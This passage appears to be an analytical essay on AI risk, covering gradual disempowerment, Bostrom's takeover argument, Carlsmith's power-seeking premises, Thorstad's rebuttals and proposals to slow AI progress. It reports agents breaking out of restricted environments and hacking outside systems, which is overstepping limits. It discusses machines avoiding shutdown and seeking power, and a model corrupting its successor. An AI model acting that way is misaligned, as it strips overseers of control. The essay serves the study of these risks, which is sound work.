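An employer can replace a worker with a machine without giving up control, since the employer still decides what the machine should do. People lose control to a machine when they cannot or will not overrule its decisions. This can happen without superhuman intelligence. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

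The philosopher Daniel Dennett considered this kind of mistake the real danger. In his 2015 essay *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* he worried that people would give "basically clueless" machines authority far beyond their competence, and he dismissed the fear that superintelligent machines would seize control. He saw nothing wrong with handing over mental drudgery, as long as people kept their own skills in practice and did not deceive themselves about what the machines understood.

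Dennett's warning suggests finding out how competent a machine is and trusting it no further. This can work well. Mathematicians did not have to trust Claude on the Riemann proof, because Lean checked the argument and people confirmed the statement. But no program can check a medical diagnosis, a prison sentence or a foreign policy in the same way.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a danger that remains even if the machines are competent. In outline, the argument runs:

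1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. Competition pushes companies and governments to use AI wherever it does these jobs better or more cheaply.
3. As they come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and people lose the means to push back by striking, resigning or refusing to obey.
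4. Losses in one area speed up losses in another, as when companies use the wealth they gain from AI to influence the laws that govern it.
5. People could therefore lose most of their influence over the future without any machine trying to take it.

States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They do not depend on taxing their citizens, so they often have less reason to listen to them. But Norway remained one of the world's most democratic countries after growing rich from oil, because its institutions were already strong. Retired people also keep their votes and pensions in most democracies, although employers no longer need them.

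Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have always lived among workers and soldiers who share their interests, and that nobody has tested whether democracy survives when the state needs almost no one. Their argument makes a loss of influence plausible but does not show that voters and governments would fail to prevent it while they still could.

Common Dreams reports that in late November 2026 Alexander Wang, who heads AI at Meta, warned that superintelligence was arriving and wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." The statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked the government to require it. The argument about competition explains why a company might sincerely dislike where the race is heading and still keep developing AI. It also implies that warnings from individual executives will achieve little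 without rules that bind their competitors.

Being more capable does not entitle a machine to choose what people should aim for. A navigation app is better than its user at finding routes, but that is no reason to let it pick the destination. In larger decisions, the goal is harder to separate from the means of reaching it. If a city asks an AI system to reduce traffic jams, any plan will trade drivers' time against pedestrians' safety. Officials who accept the plan because they cannot think of a better one also accept that trade, perhaps without noticing it. This would happen more often with a more capable system, because its plans would be better and harder to understand.

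Even if some answers to moral questions are better than others, and a superintelligence would be better at finding them, it does not follow that the machine should decide. An adult may refuse an operation that doctors rightly think is best, because the body is the patient's own. Citizens similarly have a claim to govern themselves even when an expert would govern them better. But this moral objection does not stop people from handing over decisions for convenience.

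Responsibility is harder to transfer to machines than work is. Whoever is responsible for a decision must explain it, and must pay compensation or accept punishment if it was wrong. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a man about refunds for bereavement fares, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. A legislature could make AI systems legal persons, as legislatures have done with companies, but fining an AI system would mean little unless it had money and some reason to care about losing it.

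A person can also be formally responsible for decisions without controlling them. An official who has to approve 1,000 machine decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Klainerman insists that researchers who use AI must set the goals, judge the significance of the results and take responsibility for them. It is difficult to take full responsibility for something one does not understand. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad, quoted by Off the Kuff, called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof he did not fully understand. But Alpöge had said so openly, and his code allowed others to check the result.

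Institutions have not decided how to treat such cases. Martin Bridson, the Clay institute's president, said that the institute's rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that it had not yet decided about the prize (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). Any award would go to a person. For decisions that matter more than a prize, keeping a person in charge protects human authority only if that person has the time, knowledge and power to say no.

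### Succeeding humanity or merging with it

When Vinge wrote that the human era would end, he meant that people would no longer be the most capable minds on Earth and would therefore no longer determine what happens there. For this to happen, the machines would need superior intelligence, control over factories, weapons, energy or money, and either goals of their own or owners who wanted them to have that control. Humans could then go extinct, or they could survive for a long time with little influence.

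Moravec welcomed the prospect. In *Mind Children* he described intelligent machines as the children of our minds rather than of our genes. Parents expect their children to outlive them and do not usually regard this as a defeat. In the later *Robot* (1999), he wrote that we should give these descendants every advantage and bow out once we have nothing more to contribute.

The comparison with children is incomplete. Parents do not normally have to give up their home and income before they die, and most people have never agreed to have machines as heirs. It also matters whether the machines would be conscious. If Searle was right that running a program never produces a mind, a civilisation of such machines could be highly intelligent, but no one in it would experience anything, and Moravec's hope would fail.

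Kurzweil hopes that people will merge with their machines instead of being replaced by them. Present technology is very far from this. The implant that Neuralink first placed in a patient in 2024 has 1,024 electrodes, while the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Such devices let paralysed people move a cursor by thinking, but do not make them more intelligent.

Even if the technology worked, it is unclear how much of the merged mind would be human. By Kurzweil's figures, if a person spent $1,000 on computing in the mid-2040s, their brain would do only one ten-billionth of the merged mind's calculating. If the brain had to approve every thought, the merged mind would be hardly faster than a person, because it would have to wait for the brain. Otherwise, the machine would do nearly all the thinking.

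Kurzweil answers that a person is a pattern, which can survive a gradual change of material. Our bodies already replace most of their atoms over the years. Moravec illustrated the same idea with an imagined robot surgeon that simulates a thin layer of a patient's brain. The awake patient presses a button to switch between the layer and its simulation. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and goes on to the next, until the skull is empty and the patient's mind runs on a computer.

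The patient doesn't seem to die at any single step, which makes the story persuasive. But suppose the surgeon scans the whole brain without damaging it and starts the simulation in another room. The patient is still lying on the table, and few people in that position would agree to be killed because a copy of them was running elsewhere. Yet the simulation could be identical to the one at the end of the gradual operation. If survival depends only on the pattern, the patient has nothing to fear in either case. If it also depends on the living brain, gradual replacement would slowly kill the patient, and a complete merger would replace people with minds that remembered being them.

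## Does the case for catastrophic risk depend on a singularity?

Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument that AI could cause such a catastrophe is the best known, and it starts with an intelligence explosion. Other writers have since made arguments that don't depend on an intelligence explosion.

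### The classic argument

In outline, the argument runs:

1. An AI system improves itself so quickly that it becomes superintelligent within days or months.
2. Nobody can catch up in that time, so the system gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on the world.
3. Its goals need not be humane.
4. Whatever its goals are, power helps to achieve them.
5. The system therefore takes control from people, probably for good.

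Bostrom calls the third step the orthogonality thesis. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it treats rationality and morality as entirely independent, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. The fourth step is instrumental convergence. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to make paper clips could both benefit from more money and computers, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off.

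The intelligence explosion gives the system the ability to take over, while the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence concern its motives. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) reconstructs Bostrom's reasoning this way, with low recalcitrance leading to an explosion and the explosion to a decisive advantage. Without the explosion, a system with the same motives would probably face rivals of similar ability, and its owners would have more time to notice a problem.

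Even a superintelligence would need more than intelligence to cause a rapid catastrophe. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) lists six conditions for such a catastrophe, most of them about knowledge and access. For example, the system must already know what it needs or learn it quickly, and it must turn that knowledge into control over something dangerous.

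In Luuk's simulations, a more intelligent system picks useful experiments more often but can't make them run faster. Suppose one system picks a useful experiment on purpose 90 per cent of the time, another does so 10 per cent of the time, and both otherwise choose at random. If one experiment in ten is useful, the first system picks a useful one 91 per cent of the time and the second 19 per cent, so the first learns 4.8 times as fast. The first system never learns more than nine times as fast as the second, however rare useful experiments are.

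That ceiling follows from how Luuk measures intelligence, since no system can choose well more than 100 per cent of the time. A real superintelligence might also invent quicker experiments. The model is more convincing about biology, where cells take time to grow, than about software. Luuk accepts that a purely digital route could be much faster.

### What doubt about the explosion changes

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis and concludes that the classic argument loses much of its force without it. He welcomes attempts to argue for the risk without the hypothesis but thinks they face three extra difficulties. If AI improves slowly, rivals and governments have time to respond, so it is harder to explain how one system could come to dominate. If AI ends up less powerful, those making the argument have to show that it could cause an existential catastrophe at all. Thorstad points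 out that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of one. And if the danger is more distant, there is less reason to act now.

Doubt about the explosion lowers the total risk by an amount that depends on how dangerous AI would be without it:

Total risk = (chance of an explosion × risk if it happens) + (chance of no explosion × risk without one)

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that an explosion would carry a 30 per cent risk of existential catastrophe.

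| Risk without an explosion | Total risk if an explosion has a 20% chance | Total risk if it has a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 14% | 10.4% |

Thorstad's inference holds in every row. But in the last row, someone who becomes ten times less confident in an explosion should lower their estimate of total risk by only about a quarter.

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* gives a different reply, that such a large risk deserves discussion even if a singularity is very unlikely. A 0.6 per cent chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 50 million deaths on average. If the chance of an intelligence explosion is closer to one in a billion, the average falls to two or three deaths, and the reply is much weaker. Thorstad's paper supports a low probability but does not estimate it.

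The singularity hypothesis helped to move charitable money from global health towards preventing AI catastrophe, but he suggests concentrating on problems with better evidence, such as biased systems, decisions that nobody can explain, and distorted labour markets. He thinks windfall clauses, under which AI companies would promise to share extraordinary profits, would still be worthwhile but less urgent.

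*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) goes further and calls existential risk an ideological distraction from job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement and that progress was not accelerating. METR's report on Anthropic a year later weakens the claim about acceleration, though it did not find an intelligence explosion.

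Present harms deserve attention whether or not a singularity is coming. Doubt about a singularity is a reason to prioritise them over existential risk only where the two compete for money or political effort. Sometimes one policy could help with both. For example, limiting how much computing power one company controls could address El Louadi's complaint and make it harder for one company's system to dominate.

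### Danger without an explosion

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the most detailed argument that does not need an explosion, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He relies less than earlier writers on recursive self-improvement or on one actor dominating the world. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it are true:

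1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own (65 per cent).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems with the intended goals than flawed ones that still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of the flawed systems seek power over people in high-impact ways (65 per cent).
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost all its power (40 per cent).
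6. This is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 per cent, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He relies on more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons, rather than a sudden leap in intelligence. Thorstad replies that Carlsmith has not shown in enough detail how these abilities would lead to permanent control.

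Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the fourth premise. Power may be useful for most goals, but an agent will not necessarily pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For a catastrophe, AI systems would have to pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems he examines establish that they would.

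For example, Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it refused on moral grounds. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how agents behave when they work alone. In 2026, without any intelligence explosion, agents developed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out of their restricted environments and hacked into outside systems (Garton Ash, *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, 2026). Still, an agent can break rules to finish a task without wanting permanent control over humanity.

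This dispute has little to do with how fast AI improves. An intelligence explosion would make a power-seeking system much more dangerous, but it would not by itself explain why the system sought power.

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, argued in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion might be indistinguishable from the progress already under way. He points out that nobody counts AI's leap in mathematics since 2023 as an explosion. He expects that AI, if it keeps improving at its current steady rate, will surpass people in most domains within a fairly small number of years. If he is right, steady progress could produce most of the abilities that worry Bostrom, though later than an explosion would.

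In his preface to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Smith sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people on Earth within a decade or two by designing viruses. He thinks a suicidal individual, a doomsday cult or AI agents could release them. The AI would not need a decisive advantage, or goals of its own if people released the virus. Smith notes that AI can already design viruses that do not exist in nature. The first published ones, from 2025, infect bacteria, and someone still has to make a virus in a laboratory. Even a pandemic that killed most people might not be existential in the philosophers' sense if the survivors could rebuild.

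### What self-improvement would add

Ord lists four ways in which recursive self-improvement could make AI more dangerous. His list also covers cases where AI merely speeds up research.

Even without a singularity, AI could develop too fast for safety research and companies' own deliberations to keep up, or for the public to respond. Yoshua Bengio thinks this is already happening. As an example, he says in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that AI's usefulness to hackers has grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them.

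A system with harmful goals could also deliberately corrupt its successor, which could do the same to the next. This could happen even if progress did not speed up, as long as developers let AI do much of the work of building new models and failed to check that work properly.

Ord's other two dangers are larger jumps between models, which give society less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems, and wider leads over competitors, which make it more likely that the winner takes everything.

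Suppose a company releases a new model every six months and its closest rival is six months behind. The jump from one model to the next is then the same size as the company's lead. The table gives this jump as a ratio for three kinds of growth, using the earlier growth equation with k = 0.7 a year, or 1.4 in the column for doubled speed.

| Year | Exponential growth | Exponential growth at twice the speed | Faster than exponential (p = 1.3) |
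|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 4.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 35 |

Doubling the speed of progress makes jumps and leads larger once, and then they stay the same. They keep growing only in the last column, until a lead of six months becomes overwhelming. Faster progress alone therefore makes both dangers worse, but a lead large enough for the classic argument probably requires an explosion, unless the leader was already far ahead. Even then, the rival might be able to steal the leader's model or copy its methods.

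### Whether slowing down would help

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up. Noah Smith, who quotes him in the Noahpinion post *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, thinks this could work if progress stays steady but would do little against a true explosion. Halving the speed of progress might delay an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith doubts that governments could achieve one. Vinge argued in 1993 that a country that banned the technology would just ensure that someone else got it first.

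Smith also doubts that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could make an explosion safe. Once the explosion started, human researchers would immediately fall behind, and the superintelligence would decide how to align itself.

The extra time could be worth more than Smith allows. Halving the speed doubles the time left, so researchers who would have had two years to prepare get four. How much this helps depends on how much they can finish before the intelligence explosion starts and whether their work still holds up afterwards. Smith's argument is strongest if researchers can't test safeguards for superintelligence on weaker systems. If they can, a delay of a few years might determine the outcome.

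Ord mentions other possible restrictions, including limits on how much AI capability may increase in a month and compulsory pauses when it reaches certain levels. If regulators could enforce a monthly limit, they would prevent an explosion without stopping progress. But they would need a reliable measure of capability and access to models that companies have not released.

### What to prepare for

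People who expect an explosion think most of the preparation has to happen before it begins. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the researchers who signed the September warning paper wrote that "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists problems well beyond alignment, including a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, new weapons, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. People could not always leave these problems to future AI systems, and would have to handle them much faster than their institutions were designed to work. If AI packed ten years of change into each year, a law that took three years to pass would come after thirty years' worth of change.

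Those who expect steady but dangerous progress have more reason to guard against particular harms, for example by improving security at biological laboratories. Luuk recommends restricting what AI agents can do and what secret information they can reach, however intelligent they are. In his simulation of purely digital work, requiring approval at ten points cut a superintelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8. These approvals would also slow useful work.

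Thorstad thinks present harms should get priority for money and attention. If powerful AI is far off, later generations will know more about it and probably have more money to deal with it. Safety methods designed for today's models might also be useless for whatever replaces them, much as methods for the rule-based programs of the 1980s would be of little use for neural networks.

People who are unsure which of these views is right can look for measures that make sense under more than one. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, wants plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, propose that the United States start now to build the ability to slow automated AI research, through policies that would have little downside if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.
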